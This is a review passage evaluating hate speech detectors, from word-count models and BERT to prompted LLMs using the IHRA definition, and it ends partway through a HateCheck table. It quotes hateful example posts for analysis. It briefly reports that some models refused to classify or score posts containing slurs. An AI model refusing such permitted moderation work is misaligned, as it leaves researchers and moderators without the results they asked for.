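In *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation*, Nge, Su and colleagues (2026) trained six models on several collections of labelled posts, including one from Gab and Reddit and another from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The simplest model, Delta TF-IDF, counts words and gives more weight to those that appear at different rates in hateful and harmless posts. DistilBERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTaV3 are encoder models, and Gemma-7B and gpt-oss-20b are LLMs.

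| Model | Gab and Reddit: accuracy | Gab and Reddit: macro-F1 | Stormfront: accuracy | Stormfront: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta TF-IDF | 88.9% | 0.874 | 89.7% | 0.558 |
| DistilBERT | 90.8% | 0.900 | 92.1% | 0.772 |
| RoBERTa | 91.0% | 0.902 | 93.1% | 0.811 |
| DeBERTaV3 | 90.9% | 0.903 | 92.2% | 0.802 |
| Gemma-7B | 85.6% | 0.842 | 91.1% | 0.733 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 91.9% | 0.912 | 93.2% | 0.815 |

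gpt-oss-20b was about three percentage points more accurate than word counting on both collections, but accuracy badly understates the gain on Stormfront. Only 1,196 of the 10,944 sentences there are hateful, so a program that never flagged anything would be 89.1% accurate. The accuracy and macro-F1 figures together imply that Delta TF-IDF found about 10% of the hateful sentences and gpt-oss-20b about 63%, both with a precision of roughly 70%. On Gab and Reddit, where 36% of the posts are hateful, the same calculation puts recall at about 75% for Delta TF-IDF and 89% for gpt-oss-20b, which had slightly lower precision.

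Word counting probably does well on Gab and Reddit because many hateful posts there contain words that harmless posts rarely use. On Stormfront, hateful and harmless sentences come from the same members discussing the same subjects, so single words are less useful for telling them apart. Most of the high accuracy on Stormfront comes from the large share of harmless sentences, although Nge and colleagues attribute it to the site's explicit vocabulary.

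Nearly all the improvement came with the encoder models. RoBERTa, with about 125 million parameters, scored within 0.01 macro-F1 of the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-20b on both collections. The LLM also had a lower ROC AUC than word counting, at 0.794 against 0.819 on Stormfront. Its yes-or-no decisions were better, but its scores would be less useful to an operator who wanted to move the threshold.

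The team then tried data augmentation, which adds altered copies of posts in the rarer class to the training data. The program replaced words with synonyms, swapped words, introduced typing errors and paraphrased sentences, but left important hate words and group names unchanged. Delta TF-IDF's accuracy on Stormfront rose to 98.2%, well above every neural network. This gain probably reflects a flaw in the test, although the paper presents it as a real benefit for older methods. The neural networks were tested on posts held back from training, while Delta TF-IDF was scored by repeatedly splitting the training data. If that data already included the altered copies, the model could train on one version of a post and be tested on another. Delta TF-IDF's accuracy and macro-F1 also became identical to three decimal places on every collection, which suggests that half of the test posts were now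 hateful. On Stormfront, augmentation lowered the accuracy of four of the five neural networks and raised DeBERTaV3's by only 0.7 points.

On another collection, which contains implicit hatred, no model reached a macro-F1 of 0.5 without augmentation or other adjustments. Delta TF-IDF had a ROC AUC of 0.312 on this collection, far worse than guessing, which suggests a fault in the labels or the scoring. These results are therefore weak evidence about how hard implicit hatred is to detect.

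### Pretraining on abusive text

BERT was pretrained on encyclopedia articles and books, which contain little of the language that people use in online abuse. In *HateBERT*, Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2021) continued its pretraining on about 1.5 million comments from communities that Reddit had banned for offensive, abusive or hateful content. Fewer than a fifth of the comments contained a word from the team's list of offensive terms, so a search for those terms would have missed most of the comments. For the missing word in "Women are …", BERT's top prediction was "excluded", while the retrained model's top three were all insults.

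They then fine-tuned both models on three sets of labelled tweets. The scores are macro-F1, averaged over five runs.

| What the model had to detect | BERT | HateBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 0.803 | 0.809 |
| Abusive language | 0.727 | 0.765 |
| Hate speech against migrants and women | 0.480 | 0.516 |

HateBERT's gain on offensive language is no larger than the variation between runs, but its other two gains are clearer. It was still poor at detecting hate speech, with an F1 of 0.645 for the hateful class, compared with 0.59 for flagging every tweet. The best entry in the contest that used this dataset had a macro-F1 of 0.651.

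None of the three tests measured religious hatred separately. Caselli and colleagues also acknowledge that HateBERT is skewed towards one banned community devoted to abusing fat people. A model retrained on attacks against religious groups might detect them better, but HateBERT's results do not show that it would.

### Teaching a model which words matter

A developer can list the weights of a logistic regression, but BERT's millions of parameters have no such simple reading. The passages that annotators highlighted in HateXplain offer a possible remedy. Mathew and colleagues trained BERT to give more attention to the highlighted words by adding a second term to the loss:

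total loss = classification loss + λ × attention loss.

The attention loss grows as BERT's attention weights move away from the human highlights, and λ sets how much this loss counts in training. With this loss, macro-F1 rose slightly, from 0.674 to 0.687. The model also got better at separating harmful from harmless posts about the same group, with combined ROC AUC rising from 0.76 to 0.81. However, the match between its most heavily weighted words and the highlights got worse, with F1 falling from 0.50 to 0.41.

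*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) reports a much closer match from training only one of BERT's 144 sets of attention weights, and only on posts labelled hateful or offensive. The F1 for matching words rose to 0.65. About 94% of the words the model picked out were ones people had highlighted, but it found only 58% of the highlighted words. The model's macro-F1 for classification was 0.682. The abstract says the method does not compromise fairness, but the model's ROC AUC for posts about the same group was 0.71, lower than ordinary BERT's.

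An explanation can also look convincing without showing why the model made its decision. To test for this, researchers delete the words a model has picked out and measure how far the probability of its chosen label falls. The average fall was 0.42 for Eilertsen and colleagues' model and 0.45 for ordinary BERT. The explanations from Eilertsen and colleagues' model were much closer to human ones, but they were no better at showing what had influenced it. A model can also pick out the right words and still choose the wrong label. In one of Mathew and colleagues' examples, a post called the Holocaust a hoax and said Hitler should have eradicated the Jews. BERT relied on several of the words that people had highlighted, but labelled the post offensive instead of hateful.

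### Adding the author to the text

The same words can be a joke from one person and a threat from another, so some researchers have given detectors information about the author. Albadi and colleagues added handcrafted features to their GRU for detecting Arabic religious hatred. The features raised recall but not F1, so precision must have fallen from 0.76 to about 0.72 or lower. For every 100 hateful tweets, the network found six more and wrongly flagged at least seven more harmless ones. Lowering the threshold for flagging a tweet might have had much the same effect.

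ARHNet, which Ghosh Chowdhury and colleagues built for the same task, uses the social network of a tweet's author. They linked two authors if either followed the other, and made a second network from retweets. A method called node2vec then gave each author 64 numbers based on these links, so that authors with similar connections had similar numbers. ARHNet joins these numbers to its representation of the tweet before making a prediction. Authors with no links get 64 zeros.

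The team ran twelve text networks with and without numerical community information about each post's author. Adding this information raised F1 for four networks, lowered it for four and made no difference to the other four. The reported F1 gain of 0.01 is the difference between the best result with the information and the best without it. In the best-performing design, recall rose from 0.83 to 0.89, but precision fell from 0.71 to 0.69 and ROC AUC stayed at 0.86. The team concludes that community information significantly improves detection, but the paper's figures do not support that.

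Other teams have reported larger gains. Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova (2021) describe an experiment in *Modeling Users and Online Communities for Abuse Detection* in which follower links raised F1 from 0.72 to 0.75 for racist tweets and from 0.72 to 0.83 for sexist ones. They also warn that if most posts in a dataset come from a few people, a detector can learn to recognise those people. Its score would then be a poor measure of how well it handles posts by anyone else.

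The main objection is that these systems judge people by their associates. A researcher who follows extremists to document them may look like one. The problem is particularly serious for religion, because people often follow others of their own faith. If several Shia users in the training data abused Sunnis, a detector might raise the scores of harmless posts by other Shia with similar connections. Mishra and colleagues add that users who noticed such a bias could exploit it by reporting harmless posts from the disfavoured community.

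They defend using author information because it supplies context that the text lacks, such as whether a joke about a group comes from one of its members. They prefer systems that use it to interpret a comment over systems that label the user as abusive. Even with that limit, a system could remove one person's post and keep an identical post by someone else. Gains as small and uncertain as ARHNet's do not justify moderating posts this way.

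### Splitting the decision into questions

All the detectors above learn a single judgement from labelled hate speech. *Detecting and Mapping Hate in Religious Contexts* (Schneider, Goldzycher and Volk, 2025) describes a modular alternative that needs no labelled hate speech. It uses a network trained for natural language inference, the task of determining whether one text implies another. If the network predicts that a post implies a statement such as "This text is hate speech", the system provisionally flags the post.

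The system then tests further statements to correct common mistakes. One filter tests "This text is about Muslims", "This text is about Jews" and so on for each group on a list of protected groups. If the network rejects all of them, the system withdraws the flag. The first test might flag "Teachers are vermin", but the filter should clear it because teachers are not a protected group. Other modules look for reclaimed slurs, comparisons of people with animals, and posts that condemn hatred.

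On HateCheck, a set of over 3,700 test sentences, the modules raised accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3%. But the researchers designed the modules by studying the network's errors on those same sentences, so the result on ETHOS, a collection of real comments, is better evidence. Accuracy on ETHOS rose from 69.6% to 79.6%, mostly because of the filter for protected groups. The modules for animal comparisons and for condemnations of hatred did not help there.

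An operator can see which statements the network accepted and can change the list of groups without retraining it. Separating believers from beliefs would need more work, since a post that criticises Islam may well count as "about Muslims". Schneider and colleagues give no separate accuracy for religious hatred. Their chapter maps the words in over 100,000 tweets about religion, spirituality and faith, with "religion" closer to negative sentiment and "spirituality" closer to positive. The map depends on a sentiment-rating tool, so it does not measure how many tweets were hateful.

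The method worked less well outside English. On average across Arabic, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, the extra modules did not improve results on tweets, and they helped in only half of the set-ups on translated versions of HateCheck.

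## How well do large language models do when given a written definition?

To change what a fine-tuned encoder model counts as hateful, developers have to relabel posts and retrain it. With an LLM, they can instead rewrite its instructions (the prompt), which can include a platform's policy or a definition of antisemitism. The tests below mostly concern antisemitism, and their results depend on the model, the wording of the prompt and what the definition covers.

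### How a prompt becomes a classifier

A prompt usually has a fixed part, which gives the rule and the answer format, and a slot for the post. Patel and colleagues put the definition in the system prompt, the instructions that apply to every post. They asked the model to classify a tweet, summarise its decision in one line and end with "Yes" or "No". They let the model write freely before its answer because earlier research had found that strict format rules make LLMs less accurate.

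A few-shot prompt, unlike a zero-shot one, contains some labelled examples. A chain-of-thought prompt asks the model to reason before it answers, often with the words "Let's think step by step". This can help because an LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, including the model's own reasoning. Patel and colleagues also wrote a guided version that tells the model which steps to take:

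1. Break the post into parts and explain what they convey.
2. Identify sarcasm, criticism, quotation, news reporting, coded language or ambiguity.
3. Check whether the author is promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it.
4. Compare the post with the IHRA definition and its examples.
5. Decide whether the author's stance towards Jews is favourable.

An LLM generates its answer by assigning a probability to every possible next token. If the program always takes the most probable token, the same prompt normally produces the same answer. If it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, the reasoning varies between runs, and the answer may too. Developers can then run the prompt several times and take a majority vote, a method called self-consistency. Voting improves accuracy on posts that the model usually classifies correctly, but reduces it on posts that the model usually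 gets wrong. If a model has a 70% chance of classifying a post correctly on each run, the majority of five independent runs will be right 84% of the time. If the chance is only 40%, the majority will be right 32% of the time.

Some answers are unusable. Gemma 3 12B gave no clear yes or no for 15% of posts across Patel and colleagues' prompts, and its output was often "Potentially" or a request for context. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes refused to classify a post, as if the prompt had requested antisemitic content. QwQ 32B sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Developers have to decide how to score such answers. Treating a refusal as "not hateful" lowers recall if the post was hateful, and leaving the post out may remove some of the worst abuse from the test.

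### Eight open models and the IHRA definition

Patel and colleagues tested eight models released between July 2024 and March 2025, all of them open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. They used the 11,315 IHRA-labelled tweets from Indiana University and gave each model five prompts.

| Prompt | Contents |
|---|---|
| No definition | A request to classify the tweet |
| Short definition | The request and the core IHRA definition |
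| Full definition | The request, the core definition and its examples |
| Step by step | The full definition and "Let's think step by step" |
| Guided | The full definition and the five steps above |

Adding the short IHRA definition barely changed or slightly lowered F1 for most of the models, although QwQ 32B gained 0.03. Most of the models had already learned the definition, since five of the eight referred to it unprompted when the researchers asked them to define antisemitism.

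Adding the IHRA examples improved most of the models but made Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 24B worse. Neither model's own definition of antisemitism had mentioned the IHRA, so Patel and colleagues suggest that the two models' training data contained less of the IHRA definition. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the definition from DeepSeek's model had not mentioned the IHRA either, and that model did not get worse.

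For the main test, the researchers ran each prompt 30 times per tweet and took the majority answer. They left out the two Gemma models, which flagged far too many tweets. The guided prompt raised F1 by 0.03 to 0.13 over the step-by-step prompt for all six remaining models. Llama 3.1 70B had the best F1, 0.66, up from 0.57 with the full definition alone. Mistral 24B and QwQ 32B both reached 0.58. In single runs, the guided prompt also cut Llama 3.1 8B's refusals to 0.07%.

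The team removed one step at a time to find out which ones helped, a procedure called ablation. Steps 2, 3 and 5, which covered the type of statement and the author's purpose and stance, were important for all the models. Breaking the post into parts clearly helped only Mistral 8B, whose F1 fell from 0.49 to 0.44 without that step. Removing step 4, the explicit comparison with the IHRA definition, seemed to improve the results of most models, but the definition was still in the system prompt, so this does not show that it was unnecessary. The most useful steps covered what the definition leaves out, such as how to tell whether an author is repeating a hateful statement or condemning it.

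The team also compared Llama 3.1 70B with a GPT-3.5 model that Becker and colleagues had fine-tuned on about 22,000 labelled examples. The comparison used the first, smaller version of the Indiana dataset.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, guided prompt, one run | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, guided prompt, 30 runs | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

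An LLM with a good prompt therefore did about as well as one trained on thousands of examples. Its lead of 0.03 is weak evidence that prompting is better than fine-tuning, because GPT-3.5 is an older model and Patel and colleagues relied on its published scores, having no access to it. They had also used the Indiana tweets to design their prompt. The choice of data mattered more than the choice between these models, since Llama's F1 was 0.07 lower on the third version of the dataset than on the first.

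Thirty runs per tweet raised F1 by only 0.01. Llama's guided answers averaged 372 tokens, so 30 of them took about 11,000 tokens per tweet. Repetition also gave every tweet at least one usable answer. In the single-run comparison of all eight models, the team dropped about a quarter of the tweets because at least one model had failed to answer properly.

### Mistakes that all eight models made

Patel and colleagues also examined 260 tweets that all eight models had misclassified even with the guided prompt, so a vote among the models could not have corrected them. Of these tweets, 28% involved an offensive tone or stereotypes, 25% involved quotations or news reports, and 21% involved opinions. Another 8% contained misspellings or were about something unrelated.

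Most of the mistakes involving tone or stereotypes were false positives. In one sarcastic tweet, the writer pretended to be shocked that the financier George Soros might not control all Jews. Llama 3.1 70B's output identified the sarcasm at step 2 but still labeled the tweet as spreading a conspiracy theory. In another tweet, a fan of a television star had mistyped "likes" as a slur for Jews. Llama's explanation listed the slur among the IHRA examples, which mention no slurs, and would have misled a moderator who trusted it because it cited the policy. The models also flagged a tweet about a baseball player whose nickname resembles the same slur.

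Mistakes on quotations and news reports were mostly false negatives. One tweet said that a French broadcaster had fired a Palestinian journalist for supporting her people and exposing "Israel's crimes". The annotators labelled it antisemitic, but the reason is not clear from the words alone. The annotators could look at links, images and replies, while the models received only the text. For some of the missed tweets, the models' explanations included requests for more context, and Patel and colleagues agreed that it was needed. Part of the shortfall in F1 therefore comes from missing information, which a better prompt cannot supply.

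All eight models also flagged a tweet that said weapons made in Israel "are used for genocide, for ethnic cleansing". Patel and colleagues count this as a mistake because the tweet contains no antisemitic trope under the IHRA definition. Another team started from the same definition but treated accusations of genocide as a category of antisemitism.

### Twenty-six categories in German posts

Wiedemann and Wehrend based their 26 categories on the IHRA definition. For each category, the prompt gave a short definition, its distinguishing features, and examples of posts that do and do not belong. They tested 15 open-weight models on 803 German Facebook and Telegram posts, which a master's student specialising in antisemitism had labelled. The models classified the posts in batches of ten, with and without the authors' names. The table shows F1 for deciding whether a post was antisemitic at all.

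| Model | Without author names | With author names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The researchers expected names to help because some sources, such as the Jewish weekly *Jüdische Allgemeine*, often report antisemitism without endorsing it. Names did help many of the older models, but the newest ones, from the Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4 series, gained at most 0.01. Wiedemann and Wehrend suggest that these newer models can recognise neutral reporting or criticism from the text alone. Their abstract says that names "drastically" reduce false positives, but judging by the scores, precision rose by at most about 0.04.

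Telling a model who wrote a post can also introduce bias. In *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), adding markers of the speaker's ethnicity changed some of the hate speech labels that LLMs gave, and the share of changed labels varied between ethnic groups. Larger models' labels changed less often. A name can suggest religion as well as ethnicity, so a model that is less likely to label a post hateful when it comes from a Jewish newspaper might be more likely to do so when the user has a Muslim name. Names barely improve the newest models' results, so there is little reason to risk this bias by including them.

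Gemma 4 31B's F1 of 0.83 is close to what a second person might achieve. The model matched the expert's labels on 88% of posts, while a second coder, who was not an expert on antisemitism, agreed with the expert on about 86% of 400 posts. However, the team revised the prompt after seeing common errors and added examples from the labelled posts, which were also the test set.

Identifying the category was much harder. One category had no test examples, and gpt-oss 120B reached an F1 of 0.60 on only 10 of the other 25. The table shows a selection of categories and the agreement (kappa) between the two human coders.

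| Category | Test posts | Human agreement | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boycott calls | 17 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Apartheid analogy | 23 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Jewish power and conspiracies | 121 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Genocide accusation | 61 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Israel as a terrorist state | 19 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Distortion of the Holocaust | 19 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Jews or Israel as evil | 31 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Double standards | 3 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
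| Israel solely to blame | 17 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

Some low scores probably reflect unclear categories, since human coders also disagreed about which posts applied double standards or blamed Israel alone. Unclear categories do not explain the result for "terrorist state", where the coders almost always agreed but the model found only 42% of the posts. Many categories had fewer than 20 test posts, so one or two different answers could noticeably change their F1 scores.

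### What the German totals include

Wiedemann and Wehrend chose gpt-oss 120B for the full collection because it was about five times as fast as the best models. It flagged 1.7% of the Facebook posts and 15.9% of the Telegram posts in the collection, which included only posts containing words related to Jews or Israel.

A post that only calls for a boycott or accuses Israel of genocide still counts towards these totals. The IHRA examples mention neither, and the Jerusalem Declaration does not consider boycotts antisemitic in themselves. On Facebook, accusations of genocide were negligible before the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023 but became the largest category afterwards. Wiedemann and Wehrend acknowledge in a footnote that a growing number of observers believe Israel's actions in Gaza meet the criteria for genocide, but argue that this was probably not yet true during their study period,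 which ended in January 2024. Their label therefore depends partly on a disputed judgement about the war, which an LLM cannot settle by reading a post.

The reported scores imply that about 290 of the 803 posts in the test set were antisemitic. Of these, 61 accused Israel, Israelis or Jews of genocide and 17 called for boycotts. Removing both categories would cut the total by at most 78 posts, or about 27%, and by less if some of those posts also fitted other categories. The cut would probably be larger for Facebook posts after the attacks, since accusations of genocide were so common there.

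The increase would still appear under a narrower definition, because every category grew on both platforms, including old stereotypes about Jews. But part of the rise in flagged posts reflects more discussion overall, since the number of posts mentioning Jews or Israel grew nearly fourfold on Facebook and more than ninefold on Telegram.

The model's errors are another source of uncertainty. Its precision on the test set was 0.74, but this figure does not carry over to the full collection, because the test set was deliberately rich in hard cases. The usual correction for detection errors shows the problem. For Facebook, the test set's recall of 0.86 and false positive rate of about 17% give

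(0.017 − 0.17) / (0.86 − 0.17) = −0.22.

The result for Telegram is also slightly below zero, which is impossible for a share, so nobody can calculate the true shares from the published scores.

Scores on the randomly sampled part of the test set would be more representative, but very imprecise for Facebook. About half of the 335 Facebook posts were randomly sampled, and if 1.7% of those were antisemitic, there would be only about three antisemitic posts. A better check would be to label a few hundred posts that the model flagged in the full collection and a larger sample of those it did not flag.

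### Reports of antisemitic incidents

Some monitoring groups need to find events as well as hateful posts. A news report about an attack on a synagogue may contain no hateful language, so a hate speech detector would miss it. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification* (Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2026) tested two older LLMs, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, on descriptions of such events. The descriptions covered 4,410 incidents on US campuses, recorded by the AMCHA Initiative, and 4,522 from across the United States, recorded by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL). Both organisations campaign against antisemitism. The researchers excluded campus incidents that AMCHA had listed only for opposition to Israel, so that the rest would count as antisemitic under both the IHRA definition and the Jerusalem Declaration.

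Without a definition, GPT-4o recognised 94% of the AMCHA incidents and 98% of the ADL ones as antisemitic. It flagged none of the harmless reports the team generated about events such as Passover meals and Jewish folk dance classes. Adding a brief definition of antisemitism and descriptions of the categories cut its detection of ADL incidents to 91%. For Llama, the definitions raised the share of harmless reports wrongly flagged from 2% to 13%.

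Definitions were more useful for identifying the type of incident. GPT-4o's average F1 for types involving speech, such as historical tropes and genocidal language, rose from 56% to 67%. For physical acts, such as assault and property damage, definitions slightly lowered F1, but a prompt with labelled examples raised it from 56% to 66%. Some of that gain may not be due to the examples, because the prompt also told the model to assume that every incident was antisemitic. For one type, the suppression of Jewish students' speech or assembly, this assumption alone raised F1 from 54% to 62%, and adding the examples raised it to 66%.

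The results were much worse on real campus news. Experts read 224 newspaper articles containing keywords about Jews, Israel, Palestine or Gaza, and found that 19 described an antisemitic incident. GPT-4o flagged 37 articles but was right about only 10, which gives a precision of 27%, a recall of 53% and an F1 of 36%. These figures are imprecise because there were so few incidents, but they suggest that the generated reports were too easy. A campus protest about Gaza is much harder to distinguish from an antisemitic incident than a Passover meal is. The model could shorten an analyst's reading list, but it would miss about half of the incidents.

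### Seven systems and the same sentences

Without a shared definition, each system applies its own standard for hate speech. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested four LLMs, OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation services, and Perspective API on more than 1.3 million sentences built from templates. The hostile sentences combined "all" or "some", one of 125 groups (13 of them religious) and a hateful phrase, and most added a call for hostility or harm. The researchers left definitions out of the prompts to see how each LLM would classify hate speech without one.

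The average score for hostile sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective API to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. Scores for attacks on Christians also varied widely.

| System | Average score for attacks on Christians |
|---|---|
| Mistral moderation service | 0.97 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 |
| Perspective API | 0.59 |

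These figures somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because the systems use different scales. The moderation services give a confidence score for whether a text breaks a rule, while the LLMs rated how hateful it was. OpenAI's service appeared to flag sentences that scored above 0.40, and Mistral's appeared to flag those above 0.63. Average scores of 0.81 and 0.97 could therefore lead to the same decision on many sentences.

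Differences between groups within a single system are harder to dismiss. Mistral Large tended to switch from "not hateful" to "hateful" at a score of about 0.4 for sentences about Christians and about 0.5 for sentences about Asians. An operator who applied one score threshold to both groups would therefore treat them differently from an operator who relied on the model's yes-or-no answers. Across all seven systems, hostile sentences about religious groups scored 0.74 on average, compared with 0.79 for racial groups and 0.82 for groups defined by sexual orientation.

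The systems also differed on friendly sentences that contained slurs, such as "All [slur] are great people". The sentences with antisemitic slurs scored 0.53 on average. Some systems treated the slur itself as hateful, while others gave more weight to the praise. Mistral Large often refused to score sentences containing slurs, so its averages may leave out some of the worst abuse.

Fasching and Lelkes had no human labels for the sentences, so their results show how much the systems disagree but not which is right. Giving the LLMs the same definition might reduce their disagreement, but Fasching and Lelkes did not test this. Until someone does, a platform that changes models should expect its moderation to change, even if its policy stays the same.

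*Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* reports that LLMs understood unfamiliar and semi-coded slurs for Muslims but were weaker on Islamophobic tropes. GPT-4o's improvement on antisemitic tropes in Halevy and colleagues' test suggests that describing common anti-Muslim tropes in the prompt could help. LLMs can also work in languages that some older tools do not support. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026) tests five LLMs, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on hate speech in Urdu, but excludes Perspective API because it does not cover the language.

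### A checklist instead of one question

A single yes-or-no answer hides which part of a definition the model thought a post had met. In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) split the decision into ten questions, based on the hate speech definitions of international bodies and platforms:

1. Does the post target a person or group because of a protected characteristic?
2. Is it hostile or derogatory towards them?
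3. Does it contain a slur?
4. Does it dehumanise or vilify them?
5. Does it blame them for society's problems?
6. Does it call for discrimination or exclusion?
7. Does it threaten them or wish them harm?
8. Does it encourage or endorse violence?
9. Does the author endorse the message, as opposed to quoting or mocking it?
10. Would a reasonable member of the group feel attacked?

An LLM answers each question separately, using a short explanation of the question and a few examples. It never has to say whether the post is hate speech. If it refuses to answer, the program adds the start of an answer and chooses "Yes" or "No", whichever the model assigns the higher probability. This keeps every post in the test, although a forced answer may be less reliable.

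A decision tree learned from labelled posts then turns the ten answers into a label through a series of yes-or-no branches. One version first checks for a slur and, if there is one, checks whether the post's author endorses the message. The researchers compared this method with asking the LLM directly whether a post was hate speech. The scores below are ROC AUC for Mistral 24B.

| Test set | Direct question | Checklist |
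|---|---|---|
| ETHOS | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| HateCheck | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| HateXplain | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Stormfront | 0.82 | 0.92 |

The checklist had clear advantages besides the split into questions. Its prompts contained examples, and its tree had been trained on thousands of labelled posts from other datasets, while the direct question had neither. A fairer comparison would give the direct prompt a full definition and the same number of examples. The method also needs a capable model. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model tested, did slightly worse with the checklist on two of the five test sets.

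Fine-tuning still gave better results than the checklist when the training and test posts came from the same collection. On Measuring Hate Speech, a fine-tuned Mistral 24B had a ROC AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.84 for the checklist. The checklist is also slow because it needs ten answers per post. Mistral 24B took about 1.2 seconds per post with it on one graphics card, so a million posts would take about two weeks.

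The checklist's main advantage is that people can inspect each step. One comment in the data asked who a Pride parade would want nearby if "armed hardcore conservative Muslims" attacked it. Annotators had labelled the comment not hateful, but the checklist flagged it. Girón and colleagues side with the checklist because they see implied hostility in the comment. However, the model had answered "yes" to the question about slurs partly because of the word "lunatics", which the commenter had used for critics of the police. A moderator could see that answer and overrule it.

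The decision trees made little use of the first question, on whether a post targets a protected group. The researchers explain that answers about dehumanisation or threats usually already imply a target. That assumption is less safe for religion, because a model might answer that "Islam is a cancer" is dehumanising even though the post names no people. A platform that protects believers but not their beliefs could add a fixed rule that no post is hateful unless the answer to the first question is "yes". Girón and colleagues avoided fixed rules because their datasets used different definitions of hate speech, but a platform with a single written policy does not have that problem.

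## Do high test scores mean that a detector works on ordinary posts?

All the scores reported so far depend on which posts are in the test set. A detector can score well because it recognises who wrote those posts or was trained on copies of them. The test set may also contain few of the posts that detectors tend to misclassify, or far more hate speech than an ordinary feed. When researchers corrected for authorship and copies, some published scores above 0.9 fell below 0.5.

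### One author wrote nearly all the racist tweets

Waseem and Hovy's *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (2016) presented what became one of the most widely used hate speech datasets. They searched Twitter over two months for terms such as "islam terrorism", "arab terror" and "feminazi", and labelled 16,914 of the tweets they found, 1,972 as racist, 3,383 as sexist and the rest as neither.

Tweets labelled "racist" were mostly hostile to Islam or Muslims. The ten most frequent words in these tweets included "islam", "muslims", "muslim", "mohammed", "isis", "prophet" and "#islam". One example urges people to confront "the cult of hatred and murder #Islam", which attacks the religion without mentioning its followers. Only nine users wrote all the racist tweets, while 613 wrote the sexist ones.

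Neural networks later reached F1 scores above 0.93 on this dataset. In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019) reran the code for two of these networks and found that information about the test tweets had leaked into training. The first network, by Badjatiya and colleagues, had learned its word embeddings from all the labelled tweets, including those in the test set.

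Agrawal and Awekar, who built the other network, included every hateful tweet three times to balance the classes before they divided the data into training and test sets. If 85% of the data goes into training, the chance that both other copies of a hateful test tweet are also in the test set is 0.15 × 0.15, or about 2%. The network would therefore have trained on an exact copy of about 98% of the hateful tweets in its test set. Arango and colleagues' figure of 38% is the share of all distinct hateful tweets that have copies in both sets. It is lower because most of the other hateful tweets appear only in the training set.

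Arango and colleagues fixed both leaks and tested again. They then split the data so that no author appeared in both the training and test sets. The scores are macro-F1.

| Test | Badjatiya and colleagues' network | Agrawal and Awekar's network |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 0.931 | 0.945 |
| Leak fixed | 0.731 | 0.796 |
| Authors separated as well | 0.439 | 0.349 |

When the training and test tweets came from different users, the networks found only 15% and 4% of the hateful tweets. The last row is not strictly comparable with the others because it merges racist and sexist tweets into one class. Even so, the fall suggests that the networks had largely learned to recognise individual people. One user had written 96% of the racist tweets that were still online, and another had written 44% of the sexist ones. Arango and colleagues calculate that a program that only identified those two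 users would have an F1 of 0.87.

The dataset cannot show how well either network detects hatred of Muslims in tweets by authors who are not in the training set. Arango and colleagues kept at least 85% of each class for training, so the tweets of the main author of racist tweets had to be in the training set. That left at most about 70 racist tweets for testing.

To reduce the problem, they limited each user to 250 tweets per class and added hateful tweets from Davidson and colleagues' collection. With authors still separated, macro-F1 rose to 0.78 and 0.76. These scores may also be too high, because about half of the hateful tweets now came from a collection that supplied no harmless ones. A network could therefore do well by learning to recognize tweets from that collection.

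Most hate speech datasets do not identify who wrote each post, so this kind of check is impossible on them. When Arango and colleagues asked the organisers of a SemEval contest which tweets shared an author, the organisers declined, citing privacy and arguing that detection should focus on language. Arango and colleagues accept the privacy concern but want dataset makers at least to disclose whether a few people wrote a large share of the posts. Readers could then discount a suspicious score without learning who those people are.

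### Sentences written to catch mistakes

Separating authors makes a score more trustworthy, but a single score does not show which posts a detector gets wrong. *HateCheck* addresses this with 29 "functional tests", each of which uses a set of short English sentences to test one ability. The researchers chose the tests by reviewing earlier work and interviewing 21 staff members of organisations that deal with online hate. They included only sentences with a clear label, so they left out humour and anything that needs context.

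Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences and eleven contain similar but harmless ones. The researchers wrote most of the sentences as templates, such as "I hate [group]", and filled in each one with seven groups in turn: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, immigrants and Muslims. Muslims are the only religious group among the seven. Five annotators checked every sentence, and the researchers removed the disputed ones and others from the same templates, which left 3,728 sentences.

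They tested two BERT models, one fine-tuned on Davidson and colleagues' tweets and one on Founta and colleagues', as well as Perspective API and a commercial service called SiftNinja. The table shows the percentage of sentences that each classified correctly. The examples in it use Muslims as the group.

| Test | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective API | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
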